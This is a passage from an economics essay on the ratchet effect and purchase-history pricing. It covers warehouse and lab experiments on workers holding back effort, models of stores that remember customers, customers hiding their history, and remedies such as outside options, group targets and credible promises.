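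We should be careful with a result that appears for only one of three abilities, especially since Abeler and colleagues did not register the study until June 2023, years after the fieldwork. But they found the same relationship when they repeated the experiment with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These people scored higher on the test and held back more than the warehouse workers.

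The researchers could match 154 of the online participants to their records from the ten-month trial. The workers who had held back online or mentioned a reason to do so had also held back more in the warehouse. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher on the researchers' index of online awareness slowed down by about 6 or 7 percent more. The sample is small, and the researchers' linear fit implies that the least aware workers sped up in response to an incentive to slow down, which makes no sense. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but a few workers in the warehouse seem to have understood the incentive and acted on it without this showing in the average.

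### What makes the incentive opaque

The complex contract differs from the simple one in three ways. The later target includes a random number, which is a distraction. Working fast now changes what each later click is worth, and doesn't just take away a fixed sum. And the instructions describe all this in terms of target rates, leaving people to work out the money for themselves. The researchers added these features to the simple contract one at a time, using Mechanical Turk workers and a target of 400:

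| Contract | Average clicks when there was a reason to hold back | Mentioned the dynamic incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 211 | 80% |
| With a random number in the target | 247 | 71% |
| And with an effect on the value of later clicks | 362 | 58% |
| And with the effect described in target rates (the complex contract) | 425 | 40% |

Each step made people hold back significantly less. The third row is especially informative because people clicked more when a fully informed person would have clicked less. Under the first two contracts, a fully informed person would click about 205 times in the first period. Under the last two, he wouldn't click at all, since doing nothing would halve his next target and make each later click count double.

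Difficult wording doesn't explain the pattern, since the instructions for the simple contract were slightly longer and harder to read. Abeler and colleagues also tested the complex contract without the minimum and maximum for the bonus, and separately with everything expressed in money. Neither change made much difference by itself. With both changes, people slowed down, but far less than with the simple contract.

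### Why understanding most of it is not enough

Abeler and colleagues measure how opaque an incentive is by estimating ψ (psi), the share of the later loss that a person takes into account. A ψ of 1 means the person considers the whole loss, and 0 means they consider none of it.

Under the simple contract, a person loses later everything that he earns now. If he takes only a share ψ of the loss into account, he believes he will keep a share 1 − ψ of his pay. He clicks faster until one more click is no longer worth the effort. People can only click so fast, and the effort that each further click requires rises very steeply near that limit. In the model that Abeler and colleagues fitted to the Mechanical Turk workers, it rises with about the 16.5th power of the number of clicks. Somebody who ignores the later loss clicks about 491 times, which gives

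clicks ≈ 491 × (1 − ψ)^(1/16.5).

A person who sees half the loss therefore clicks about 471 times, one who sees three quarters of it about 451 times, and one who sees 90 percent of it about 427 times. Most people click almost as fast for a little money as for a lot, so only near-complete awareness of the loss slows them much. A person who sees the whole loss still clicks about 205 times because people get a small satisfaction from clicking for its own sake, which the formula leaves out.

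Under the complex contract, a person's effort can drop suddenly. He can click fast now and face a harder target later, or do nothing now and get an easy one. As he becomes more aware of the later loss, the first plan gradually becomes less attractive, but he keeps to it until the second is better. In the model, he switches when ψ is around 0.85. Just below that point, he works almost as hard as somebody who is unaware of the later loss.

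This would help explain why ten months of experience made so little difference in the warehouse. Workers could have learned quite a lot about the targets without changing their speed. But nobody has varied ψ directly. The researchers infer it from behavior, and the result depends on the shape they assume for the cost of effort. They also treat all the participants in a group as one average person. If some understand the contract completely and others not at all, their average can look like partial understanding, and the link with the Cognitive Reflection Test suggests people do differ a lot.

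The company benefited from the opacity. Abeler and colleagues estimate that it would have had to pay at least 30 percent more in bonuses to get the same effort from workers who fully understood the scheme. The treated new hires lost the equivalent of at least 6 percent of an average weekly bonus by working harder than was good for them. But they might not have been better off if everybody had understood the scheme, because the company might then have chosen a different one. In some versions of the model, the company does best by setting targets so high that nobody earns a bonus.

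### The tire builders and the warehouse workers

The warehouse evidence does not contradict what Mathewson heard. His tire builders could count their loss in dollars because the plant had already cut their rate. Shearer's tree planters knew beforehand that working too fast would lead to a cut. In the warehouse, the loss came weeks later through a slightly higher target, and a worker would have had to calculate it.

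The tire builders could also learn from each other. Abeler and colleagues speculate that harsh and sudden cuts in the early factories gave the more sophisticated workers a strong motive to warn the others and organize them. Once a department has agreed on $7 a day, a worker can hold back without understanding the ratchet effect. The new hires in the warehouse had little reason to organize, since each treated worker's speed affected only his own target.

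The people most likely to hold back are those who have already suffered a cut, who know exactly what would trigger one, or who work with someone who does. Among other workers, holding back seems largely confined to the minority who consider how a good week will affect their later pay. Abeler and colleagues cite representative samples in which 64 percent of people get at most one of the three reflection questions right. Warehouse workers who scored in that range hardly responded to the complex contract. The evidence from those workers comes from a few minutes of clicking, though, and nobody has yet tested a clearly explained ratchet on a large workforce in an ordinary job.

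## Why does a buyer wait or hide, and do real buyers do it?

Most of the warehouse workers kept working as if their speed would not affect their later targets, and the company gained from that. Similarly, a store that remembers what its customers bought makes money from its records if the customers don't think ahead, but it can earn less than a store that keeps no records if they do.

### A store that remembers its customers

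Suppose a store sells coffee for two months. Each customer wants one bag a month and values it the same in both months. These values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so 40 percent of customers value a bag above 0.6. (If 1 stands for $20, then 0.6 is $12.) The coffee costs the store nothing, and next month's money counts as much as this month's. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) solves this case and traces the general model back to *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988).

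If the store commits to one price p for both months, a share 1 − p of the customers buy each month, and the store earns p(1 − p) a month. The best price is 0.5, which earns the store 0.25 a month and 0.50 in total. Armstrong (2006) points out in *Price Discrimination* that a store that can commit has no better plan, even if it is free to charge past buyers a different price.

Now suppose the store keeps records and can't commit. We can work out what happens by starting with the second month. Say everyone with a value above some cutoff t bought in the first month and everyone below it refused. The past buyers then have values between t and 1. If t is at least 0.5, the store's best price for them is t, which all of them will pay. The other customers have values between 0 and t, so the best price for them is t/2, which half of them will pay.

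The first price depends on the customer whose value is exactly t. If he buys at a first price of p₁, he gains t − p₁ now and nothing next month, when the store will charge him t. If he refuses, he gains nothing now and t − t/2 = t/2 next month, when the store will charge him t/2. Since he is at the cutoff, the two gains must be equal, so p₁ = t/2. To sell to everyone above the cutoff, the store can therefore charge only half of what the coffee is worth to the customer at the cutoff.

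Its total profit is what it earns from first-month sales, from past buyers in the second month, and from everyone else in the second month:

(t/2)(1 − t) + t(1 − t) + (t/2)(t/2) = 1.5t − 1.25t².

This is largest at t = 0.6. The store therefore charges 0.3 in the first month, and 40 percent of the customers buy, which brings in 0.12. In the second month, it charges those customers 0.6, which brings in 0.24. It charges everyone else 0.3, and another 30 percent of all customers buy at that price, which brings in 0.09. The total is 0.45, or 10 percent less than the store could have earned by promising a price of 0.5 and sticking to it.

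Customers with values between 0.3 and 0.6 refuse a first price below their value. A customer with a value of 0.5 gains 0.2 if he buys now, and then turns down next month's price of 0.6. If he refuses now, he gains the same 0.2 next month. With a little discounting, the store's prices change in a way that gives him a reason to refuse. At a discount factor of 0.9 for both sides, the first price is about 0.33, and next month's prices are 0.59 for past buyers and 0.30 for the others. He would then gain 0.17 by buying now and 0.18, after discounting, by refusing.

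The customers who value the coffee most don't wait. A customer who values it at 0.8 gains 0.5 in the first month and 0.2 in the second if he buys both times, for a total of 0.7, but only 0.5 if he refuses at first. He would lose more by going without coffee for a month than he would save from the lower price. In the simple example with two types of worker, by contrast, the able workers hid their ability.

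Customers benefit from the store's inability to commit. Together they gain 0.325, compared with 0.25 when the price is 0.5 in both months. Armstrong notes that every customer who buys anything is better off, including the keen ones who pay 0.6 later, because they paid so little at the start. He warns that a ban on this kind of pricing could therefore harm customers, because it would commit the store when the store can't commit itself.

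### When customers don't see it coming

Economists call customers *naive* or *myopic* if they buy whenever the price is below their value, without asking what the store will learn. *Sophisticated* customers look ahead, as they did above. If everyone is naive, a first price of p sells to everyone with a value above p. In the second month, the store charges these people p again and everyone else p/2. Its profit is

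2p(1 − p) + p²/4 = 2p − 1.75p²,

which is largest at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. By coincidence the profit is also 4/7. Customers who refuse at first pay 2/7, or about 0.29, if they buy in the second month.

The store now earns more than the 0.50 it could get by committing to one price, even though its records and the customers' tastes are the same as before. In this example, remembering customers raises the store's profit only when they don't foresee being remembered.

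A store can also be wrong about its customers. Suppose it sets prices for naive customers, but its customers are sophisticated and know what it will do. It charges 0.57 in the first month, then 0.57 again to those who bought and only 0.29 to those who refused. Only customers with values above 0.86 are then better off buying in the first month, and the store earns 0.33 instead of the 0.57 it expected.

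| | First price | Later price for past buyers | Later price for others | Store's profit | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store commits to one price | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Store remembers, customers foresee it | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Store remembers, customers don't foresee it | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Store wrongly expects them not to foresee it | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

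Real customers are presumably a mix of sophisticated and naive. Patel and colleagues model a store that knows how many of its customers are sophisticated but not which ones. By their formulas, the store does better by remembering customers than by committing to a price of 0.5 only while fewer than about 37 percent of them are sophisticated. Its profit keeps falling, to roughly 0.44, until that share reaches about 63 percent. The store then stops charging naive customers a high first price and starts low instead.

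After that, a larger share of sophisticated customers slightly raises the store's profit, which climbs back to 0.45 when everybody is sophisticated. Profit rises even though a naive customer brings in more money than a sophisticated one, because naive customers make bluffing easier for the others. Naive customers refuse only when the price really is too high, so when some are present, a bluff is more believable and sophisticated customers bluff more. When everybody is known to look ahead, the store has reason to suspect that a refusal is a bluff.

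*Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information* (Taylor, 2004) reaches a similar conclusion about stores that sell their customer lists. In the model, as Armstrong describes it, one firm sells a product in the first period, and a different firm sells a related product in the second. The first firm can sell the second a list of its buyers. If customers are naive, the first firm charges more than it would without the list, because a customer who accepts a high price is a more valuable name to sell. Stopping the sale of lists would then help customers and lower the firms' profits. With sophisticated customers, the firms would earn more if they couldn't trade the list.

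### More months, and tastes that change

Customers have more reason to hide when the relationship lasts longer than two months. Take the shopper who would pay $20 for his coffee, and suppose the only other kind of customer would pay $12. With one later month and a discount factor of 0.9, hiding is worth $7.20 to him. The store can still get him to buy at $12.80, because he then gains the same $7.20 now. The other customers refuse that price, so the store learns which kind each customer is.

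If there are two later months, hiding is worth $7.20 + $6.48 = $13.68. The store would have to lower its first price to $6.32 to make buying in the first month as attractive as hiding. But anyone who values coffee at $12 would also buy at $6.32, so the store would learn nothing from the sale. This is the take-the-money-and-run problem again, and adding months makes it worse.

Hart and Tirole analyzed a long relationship of this kind, in which the seller gradually learns what the service is worth to the buyer and may be unable to promise not to use that knowledge. Patel and colleagues report that later models usually predict revenue well below what a fixed price would bring in. The most extreme result comes from Devanur and colleagues (2019), who model a relationship that continues indefinitely. If the buyer's value can be as low as zero, and the next period counts at least half as much as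 the current one, the model has an equilibrium in which the seller gives the good away in every period.

I would not take that as a forecast, because Patel and colleagues find that the giveaway equilibrium disappears once some customers are naive, however few. Under two further conditions, which they consider mild, the seller then earns at least a fixed fraction of what it could earn with commitment. That fraction depends on how patient both sides are. They also find that such outcomes are possible when everyone is sophisticated. The same assumptions therefore allow very different outcomes, and the theory does not settle how much the seller loses in long relationships.

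The models so far also assume that a customer's taste never changes. If he may have gone off coffee by next month, a purchase today reveals less about him, and he has less to lose by making it. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (Banchio and Yang, 2021) studies a two-period model in which a customer who values the good more today is likely to value it more next time. Under some technical conditions, however strong or weak that link is, a seller who can't commit to later prices earns no more than by posting all the prices in advance. Records therefore don't become profitable as tastes become less stable.

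Their proof starts with what the seller would do if it could commit. It would promise past buyers a loyalty discount, a lower price than everyone else gets. Somebody who wants coffee today will probably want it next month too, so he would pay extra now for the right to a discount then. But once he has bought, the seller has evidence that he is keen and would rather charge him more. Customers can predict this, so a seller that can't commit can't sell them the discount. At best, it can charge both groups the same price. Banchio and Yang point out that companies do try to change or cancel their loyalty programs, and that customers have sued AutoZone, Staples and AT&T over theirs.

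The result depends on keen customers staying keen. If someone who buys today is less likely to want the good next time, the seller has no reason to charge them more, and pricing by purchase history can be profitable even without commitment.

In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, even a buyer who doesn't value the good much may turn down a low price that he would be happy to pay, because a keener buyer would never turn it down. By giving up what he would gain at that price, he shows the seller that he really isn't keen. To avoid losing the sale, the seller may start with a price below the lowest value that any buyer could have. The buyer is acting strategically, but he reveals his true preference instead of hiding it.

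### When customers gain from being known

Acquisti and Varian (2001) found in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* that records of past purchases were worthless in their simplest model. This puzzled them because supermarkets, airlines and credit card companies had spent many millions of dollars on systems for recording purchases.

The model has two kinds of customer, who each visit twice. Suppose half value a bag of coffee at $20 and half at $12, with no discounting between visits. At a fixed price of $12, everyone buys twice and the store earns $24 per customer. At a fixed price of $20, only the keen half buy, and the store earns an average of $20 per customer. If the store uses its records, the best it can do is sell two bags to each keen customer and one bag, for $12, to each of the others. A keen customer could gain $8 by imitating the others, so the store can charge him at most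 $32 for two bags that are worth $40 to him. It then earns an average of $22 per customer.

The $22 is exactly halfway between $20 and $24 because, in the model, the plan that uses records always earns the average of what the two fixed prices earn. The better fixed price therefore always beats it, even though the store can commit to its plan. The records don't help because keen customers can see through the plan and act like everyone else.

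If all the customers were myopic, the store could charge $20 on the first visit and offer $12 on the second to those who had refused. It would earn $26 per customer. Compared with a fixed price of $12, keen customers would pay $40 for two bags instead of $24, and the others would get one bag instead of two. But with these numbers, the plan would beat the fixed price only if more than 86 percent of the customers were myopic. Patel and colleagues' formulas give a lower threshold of about 63 percent. The exact figure depends on the model, but in both, a modest number of customers who look ahead is enough to make using the records unprofitable.

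Acquisti and Varian's other answer to their puzzle is that stores use records to improve the service as well as to set prices. A store that knows its customer can offer him one-click ordering or useful recommendations, so a second purchase may be worth more to him than the first. Suppose that with this service the second bag is worth $30 to a keen customer and $13 to the others. The store would earn an average of $25 per customer whether it sold both bags to everybody or only to the keen half. But it can offer one bag for $12, or two bags with the service for $42. The keen customers choose two, which leaves them the same $8 they would gain from buying one. The others buy one, so the store earns an average of $27 per customer.

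This works only if the service is worth much more to keen customers than to the others. If it added $5 to the value of the second bag for everyone, the store would go back to a fixed price. It also matters when the store collects the $42, because if it charges $12 on the first visit and $30 on the second, a keen customer may come back posing as a new customer and pay $12 for another bag without the service.

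### Coming back as a stranger

The customer could also buy coffee now and keep the store from recognizing him when he returns, instead of going without it for a month to stay off the store's records. Acquisti and Varian mention deleting cookies, using several credit cards or anonymous payment, and staying out of loyalty programs as ways to do this.

In the earlier example, the store charges 0.3 at first, then 0.6 to past buyers and 0.3 to everyone else. If hiding is free, a customer who values the coffee at 0.8 can buy twice at 0.3 and gain 1.0 in total instead of 0.7. A customer who values it at 0.5 can buy in both months and gain 0.4 instead of 0.2. Neither can affect the store's prices alone, so both hide, as does everyone else who values the coffee at more than 0.3.

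But when everybody hides, the store has no past buyers to charge 0.6. It can't tell its customers apart, so it charges all of them 0.5 in both months. The customer with a value of 0.8 now gains 0.6, less than he did before anyone could hide. The one with a value of 0.5 gains nothing. Customers' total gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, while the store's profit rises from 0.45 to 0.50.

Customers lose because their anonymity solves the store's commitment problem. The store set a low first price to attract people who feared a higher price later. Anonymous customers don't have that fear, so the store no longer needs the low price. Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman, in *Who Benefits From Online Privacy?*, call it a paradox that free anonymity gives the firm its highest profit. The published version, *Hide and Seek* (2012), reports that consumers can benefit when anonymity becomes more expensive, up to a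 point after which further increases hurt them.

Lagerlöf (2018), in *Surfing Incognito*, allows for some customers to hide and others not. In his model, a customer's first purchase stays off the record with a certain probability, and he knows before he buys whether it will. His formulas give these results when nobody discounts the future:

| Share of customers who are hidden | Price in the first month, and later for anyone without a record | Later price for recorded buyers | Customers' total gain | Store's profit |
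|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.450 |
| A quarter | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.327 | 0.464 |
| Half | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.319 | 0.480 |
| Three quarters | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.296 | 0.494 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The gains don't count any trouble or expense that hiding causes. A little hiding helps customers as a group slightly, because hidden customers who value coffee moderately no longer have to skip the first month, and prices hardly change. As more people hide, the store can no longer assume that a customer without a record has little interest in coffee, so it raises the price for everyone without a record. This also hurts people who do have little interest in coffee, who had nothing to hide and used to get it for 0.3.

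Lagerlöf also finds that people can hide too much or too little, counting the store's gains as well as the customers'. A customer who hides to save money next month only takes that money from the store, so nothing is gained overall. But if hiding lets him buy coffee he would otherwise refuse, both he and the store benefit, and he ignores the store's share. People hide too much when they care about the future as much as the present, because saving money is then the stronger motive, but they can hide too little when they care little about the future.

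He assumes that customers decide how much to hide before they know what a particular product is worth to them, much as people choose a browser setting and leave it alone. I find this plausible, and it suggests that hiding may require less foresight than waiting. A shopper who waits has to think about next month's price every time he sees something he likes, while one who blocks cookies decides only once, and may have done so for a reason unrelated to price.

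Customers may also have to hide more than their purchases. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) models a seller who watches two friends on social media before a new video game comes out. Friends who talk about the game a lot probably have similar tastes, so the first one's purchase helps the seller set a price for the second. Only buyers who really want the game have a reason to keep quiet about it. They give up some of the pleasure of talking to each other, and they can end up worse off than if they had not tried to hide. The seller still gains a good deal from watching them and loses little when they know they are being watched. We therefore can't assume that hiding always defeats the seller, even though customers' foresight wipes out the benefit of keeping records in the coffee example.

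### What shoppers say and what they do

People dislike the idea of personal prices. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *Does everyone have a price?*, surveyed representative samples of Dutch adults twice in 2016. The first survey told 1,233 respondents that web shops can use data about visitors to charge them different prices for the same product. More than 80 percent considered this unacceptable and unfair to some degree, and more than 72 percent leaned towards banning it. Describing it as a discount helped only a little, as about 65 percent still found it unacceptable.

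Far fewer people thought it had happened to them. About 57 percent said they had never experienced it, and 4 percent said they had often or very often. Customers seldom see what others pay, so many could have paid a personal price without knowing. Between 56 and 65 percent worried about paying more than others or about not noticing when a shop adjusted its prices.

None of this shows whether anyone turned down a good price or cleared their cookies to get a better one later. The second survey, in which Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked 1,202 people about 15 practices, gives some reason for doubt. People objected most to a hotel site that charges Apple users more. 77 percent gave it one of the two lowest ratings on a seven-point scale, and 2 percent gave it one of the two highest. They objected least to supermarket discounts for loyalty card holders, which 44 percent rated very favorably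 and 12 percent very unfavorably.

Loyalty cards record what people buy. The same public that condemns personal prices is thus fairly happy to hand over the information such prices are based on, at least in return for a discount. Acquisti and Varian likewise describe supermarket cards and frequent-flyer programs as extremely popular. We can't tell from this popularity whether cardholders have weighed the discount against what the store might do with their records and decided that the discount is worth more, or simply don't think about the records.

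Customers who do think about it would often struggle to work out what to do, because stores rarely publish their rules. Armstrong gives the example of a supermarket that notices when a customer's loyalty card has gone unused and sends him a voucher to win him back. A shopper who knew this could leave his card at home for a few weeks to get the voucher, but the supermarket doesn't want to advertise this. Unlike Shearer's tree planters, most shoppers have no definite threat to respond to.

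The evidence that long-standing customers pay more is stronger than the evidence that they try to avoid it. In 2018, the British charity network Citizens Advice formally complained to the competition authority about "loyalty penalties". E.CA Economics (2020), a survey of research for that authority, quotes its definition: businesses on average charge higher prices to existing customers who stay than to new customers or those who negotiate. This resembles the coffee store, which charges 0.6 to past buyers and 0.3 to everyone else. The penalty would be hard to sustain if most customers left or haggled as soon as their price rose. But people may stay because switching is a nuisance, so staying doesn't show that they failed to foresee the higher price.

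In the best-known story about hiding from an online store, a regular Amazon customer deleted his cookies in 2000 and saw the price of a DVD drop, according to press reports that Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite. It looked as though Amazon was charging its existing customers more. Amazon said that it had only been testing random discounts, and it refunded everyone who had paid more than the average price. A single anecdote is weak evidence of how buyers behave, but it suggests that customers can also respond to personal prices by complaining in public. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that stores may fear such complaints.

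Buyers may sometimes hide their behavior from sellers who aren't using it to set prices. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite a 2014 study that found no evidence that airlines raise the price of a ticket when somebody keeps looking at it, though many people suspect they do. A traveler who clears his cookies before booking may therefore be protecting himself from an increase that would not have happened. In 2012, the office supply store Staples showed visitors different prices based on their location, so hiding past purchases would not have helped.

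In a laboratory experiment on pricing by purchase history, many buyers let the firm track their purchases. They became less willing to do so over time, which would fit the slow learning that Cooper and colleagues saw in their factory game. But buyers who were more concerned about privacy were also less likely to allow tracking, so some may have hidden because they dislike being watched, regardless of how tracking affected the price.

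Field evidence that buyers hide is much thinner than the theory, partly because successful hiding is hard to detect. In a store's records, a past customer who has deleted his cookies and changed his card looks the same as a new one.

Waiting is easier to see, but bargain hunters also wait, and there can be many of them. Suppose that each customer wants only one coffee grinder, that values again run evenly from 0 to 1, and that everyone has a discount factor of 0.9. The store keeps no records and can't commit to its later price, and customers know it will want to cut the price once the keenest buyers have bought. The store starts at 0.47 and then charges 0.42. Only the 15 percent of customers with values above 0.85 buy at once. Another 38 percent, with values between 0.47 and 0.85, would gain from buying in the first month but wait for the lower price. They have no purchase history to protect,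 because the store keeps no records.

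## What makes people willing to reveal themselves?

Most remedies for hiding either stop the principal from making a person's terms worse or spread the consequences over so many people that his own action hardly matters. They don't change what he knows about himself or how much his actions reveal.

### Somewhere else to go

In most ratchet models, a worker who leaves his firm gets the same payoff whether or not he is able, as if his only alternative were unemployment. *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers* (Kanemoto and MacLeod, 1992) lets other firms hire him. According to Charness and colleagues, it shows that this can eliminate the ratchet effect, even if the other firms know nothing about his past output. An able worker produces more at any firm, so a job that pays by output is worth more to him than to a less able worker. His current firm can't offer him worse terms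 than he would get elsewhere without losing him.

Charness and colleagues tested this with their food-stand game. In it, 159 students in France played the firms and the able workers, while a computer played the less able workers. The students first played five one-stage rounds. They then played 20 two-stage rounds, and the computer matched them with new partners each time.

Without competition, able workers chose the low output about 4 percent of the time in one-stage rounds and 61 percent of the time when a second stage followed. Nine of the 14 able workers usually hid their ability, four never did, and one seemed to choose almost at random. Hiding was the better strategy because firms charged the high second-stage fee 92 percent of the time after seeing high output and 12 percent of the time after seeing low output.

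In another version of the game, each worker had two firms. Both offered him a fee for the second stage, but only the firm he had already worked for knew what he had produced. Able workers never hid their ability in this version, choosing the high output all 180 times.

A firm that doesn't know the worker does best to ask for the low fee of 30, which any worker would accept, because only one worker in three is able. An able worker therefore leaves if his old firm asks for 66. Firms that had seen a high output still asked for 66 in 54 of the 180 cases, and they lost the worker in 51 of them. A worker who had shown his ability got at least one offer at the low fee 97 percent of the time.

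Charness and colleagues also tried the reverse, with two workers for each firm. Able workers hid their ability only 12 percent of the time, and one person accounted for 11 of the 19 cases. Hiding pays off only later, and only if the firm keeps the worker on. After seeing low output, firms offered the job to the other worker first 37 percent of the time. They also asked for the high fee 46 percent of the time, which is a better gamble with two workers, because if one refuses, the other may be an able worker who accepts. An able worker who hid could therefore lose the job, or keep it and pay the high fee anyway.

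We can estimate what each choice was worth by applying the firms' actual behavior to the payoffs in the game:

| | Able workers who hid | Expected earnings from revealing | Expected earnings from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm for each worker | 61% | 72 | 88 |
| Two firms for each worker | 0% | 104 | at most 93 |
| Two workers for each firm | 12% | 69 | 61 |

In this small experiment, able workers hid their ability at least 52 percent of the time in every session without competition and at most 27 percent of the time in every session with it.

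Able workers earned an average of 80 per round without competition, 104 when firms competed for workers, and 44 when workers competed for jobs. When workers competed, they revealed their ability because hiding it no longer helped them, and firms took most of the benefit. People's willingness to reveal themselves is therefore not evidence that they are being treated well.

An outside option protects a worker only if what he is hiding is useful elsewhere. Charness and colleagues point out that Kanemoto and MacLeod's reasoning doesn't apply when the secret is about the firm's technology. If the tire builders had discovered that one machine could run faster than the foreman thought, they couldn't have taken that discovery to a plant with different machines. Ickes and Samuelson (1987), in *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations*, proposed that the firm address this case by committing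 to move workers between jobs, since a worker who won't be at the same machine next year has little reason to keep its target low.

Competition should protect shoppers in a similar way. A second coffee shop that doesn't know our shopper would pay $20 has to set its price for customers in general, and this limits what the first shop can charge him. But he may lose this protection if switching shops is a nuisance, as it is in many of the markets where long-standing customers pay more.

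### Sharing the consequences

An employer can also base later terms on a whole group's output, so that each worker's own output has little effect on those terms. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, compared this with individual targets. They paid students at Texas Tech University 20 cents for every fundraising letter they sealed in an envelope. The students worked for two ten-minute periods.

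Some students got 20 cents throughout. Others knew that the rate would fall to 10 cents in the second period if they completed more than 29 letters in the first. A third set worked in groups of seven, and the rate fell for everybody in the group if at least four went over 29. A fourth set had the same group rule but could talk among themselves for three minutes before starting.

| What determined the second-period rate | Average letters in the first period | Students who completed 29 or fewer |
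|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed rate) | 34.6 | 24% |
| The student's own output | 29.4 | 71% |
| The group's output | 33.5 | 29% |
| The group's output, after a discussion | 31.7 | 53% |

Students clearly held back under individual limits, but under group limits with no discussion, their output did not differ significantly from that of students with a fixed rate.

An average student gave up about $1.10 by stopping at 29 letters, while keeping the higher rate was worth about $4.50 to him in the second period. Stopping was therefore well worth it if his own output determined the rate. In a group, stopping made a difference only if exactly three of the other six students went over the limit. If the others worked as fast as the students with a fixed rate, the chance of this was about 12 percent. Stopping would have paid only if the chance had been at least about 25 percent.

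So each student did better by working at full speed, even though the group would have done better if enough members had held back. If 71 percent of students go over the limit, a group of seven will lose the higher rate almost nine times out of ten. Like the workers in the food-stand game when there was a surplus of them, the students revealed what they could do without being rewarded for it.

The discussion didn't change anyone's financial incentives. The students worked behind screens and couldn't check whether the others kept to an agreement, but many held back anyway. Mathewson's tire builders had much better opportunities to agree on a limit and enforce it. Cardella and Depew suggest that group targets will work best where workers have little contact with each other, for example when they work remotely.

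This experiment is better evidence for the effect of group targets than the warehouse trial is, because the warehouse workers hardly held back under either shared or individual targets. The students knew exactly where the limit was and what they would lose by exceeding it.

Holding back also seems to have made the students less skilled. In the second period, when nobody had a reason to hold back, students who had faced an individual limit completed 39.8 letters on average, compared with 44.6 for students with a fixed rate. The lower pay some of them received explains little of the gap, because students in a follow-up where everyone's rate dropped to 10 cents still completed 43.6. Cardella and Depew attribute most of the difference to lost practice. An employer whose workers hold back may therefore also lose output later.

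### Promises worth keeping

A firm may keep a promise because breaking it would cost more in the long run. In the simple two-stage example, a firm that kept an able worker's later fee down to 35 earned 60 from him in total, whereas it earned 50 from one who hid. Suppose that the firm replaces its workers after every two stages, and that the newcomers know how it treated the people before them. If it breaks its promise and charges 50, it gains 15 from each able worker once. From then on, able workers hide, and the firm earns 10 less from each of them. If it gives each new generation of workers a weight of 0.6 relative to the one before, the later losses add up to

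10 × (0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + …) = 15,

which is exactly what it gained. A firm that cares more about the future than this should keep its promise. One that is about to close the plant has no such reason.

*Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* (Carmichael and MacLeod, 2000) studies how a patient firm can overcome the ratchet effect. It discusses Lincoln Electric, an American welding equipment maker that has long paid piece rates. The company's policy is not to change a rate, however much a worker earns from it, unless the method of doing the job changes. Its success suggests that a firm can make such a promise believable, but we can't tell from a single company how much of that success comes from the promise.

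The exception for new methods is reasonable, since a better machine can make the old rate far too generous, but it also leaves room for abuse. Cardella and Depew list ways firms have cut rates without openly breaking their word, such as hiring new workers for the job at a lower rate, moving existing workers to jobs with different rates, or reclassifying the job. Workers who have seen this happen may not trust a promise that covers only the rate for their current job.

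Ekmekci and colleagues show that a firm may be able to keep its promises even if no new workers arrive. In their model, the firm can commit to only one period at a time, but it deals with very many workers, who all find out when it mistreats one of them. A few able workers reveal themselves in each period. The firm gives them more work, pays them enough to leave them a good profit, and promises to continue this for several more periods. After that, it takes the whole surplus.

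Once workers have revealed that they are able, the firm could stop paying their reward early. But then no other workers would reveal themselves. In each period, the firm therefore weighs the rewards it still owes against what it expects to learn from other workers. Able workers must reveal themselves gradually, because if they all did so at once, the firm would have nothing left to learn and no reason to continue the rewards.

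Keeping a promise to reward workers who reveal their ability is worthwhile for a firm only if the information is valuable enough. In an example from Ekmekci and colleagues, each unit costs a less able worker 3 to produce. If it costs an able worker 2, a very patient firm can get able workers to reveal themselves. If it costs an able worker 2.5, the firm can't, because it would gain less from learning who is able than it would spend on the rewards.

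The model assumes an effectively endless workforce. With a fixed number of workers who are patient enough, the arrangement fails. The firm would stop paying rewards once the last able worker revealed himself, so he won't reveal himself. The firm would then have nothing more to learn after the second-to-last worker revealed himself, so he won't either, and so on back to the first. Replacing workers who leave with new ones whose ability is unknown can solve this problem, because the firm then always has more to learn.

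Support for this mechanism is almost entirely theoretical. Ekmekci and colleagues mention a few cases that fit their predictions, such as the pay cut that the main cast of *The Simpsons* accepted in 2011, years after they had proved themselves. But the actors accepted it to keep the show on the air, which is a simpler explanation.

Communication helped students hold back together in the envelope experiment, but in Ekmekci and colleagues' model it encourages workers to reveal themselves, because they know that others will hear about any mistreatment and respond. A firm that intends to keep its promises may therefore benefit from letting its workers talk to each other, while a firm that plans to cut their rates would prefer that they didn't.

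### Discount groups that are hard to invade

Shoppers may be able to protect themselves through the groups they join. *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2022) models customers who choose a group before a store sets its prices. A customer might join a group by logging in, deleting an account, or using a virtual private network to appear to be in another country. The store sees how many customers of each kind are in each group, but it must charge everyone in a group the same price. A grouping is "strategy-proof" if no customer can gain by being the only one to switch groups.

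Suppose a store has 100 customers, of whom 70 would pay $20 for a bag of coffee and 30 would pay $12. With a single price, the store charges $20 and earns $1,400, since a price of $12 would earn only $1,200. Now 45 of the customers who would pay $20 and all 30 of the others join a discount club. The store can sell 75 bags to the club at $12 or 45 bags at $20. It earns $900 either way, and we assume it charges $12.

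The 25 keen customers outside the club still pay $20, but none of them would gain by joining. With one more keen member, the store could earn $920 from the club by charging $20 and only $912 by charging $12, so it would raise the price to $20. If the club had only 40 keen members, another could join without affecting the price, so keen customers would keep joining until there were 45.

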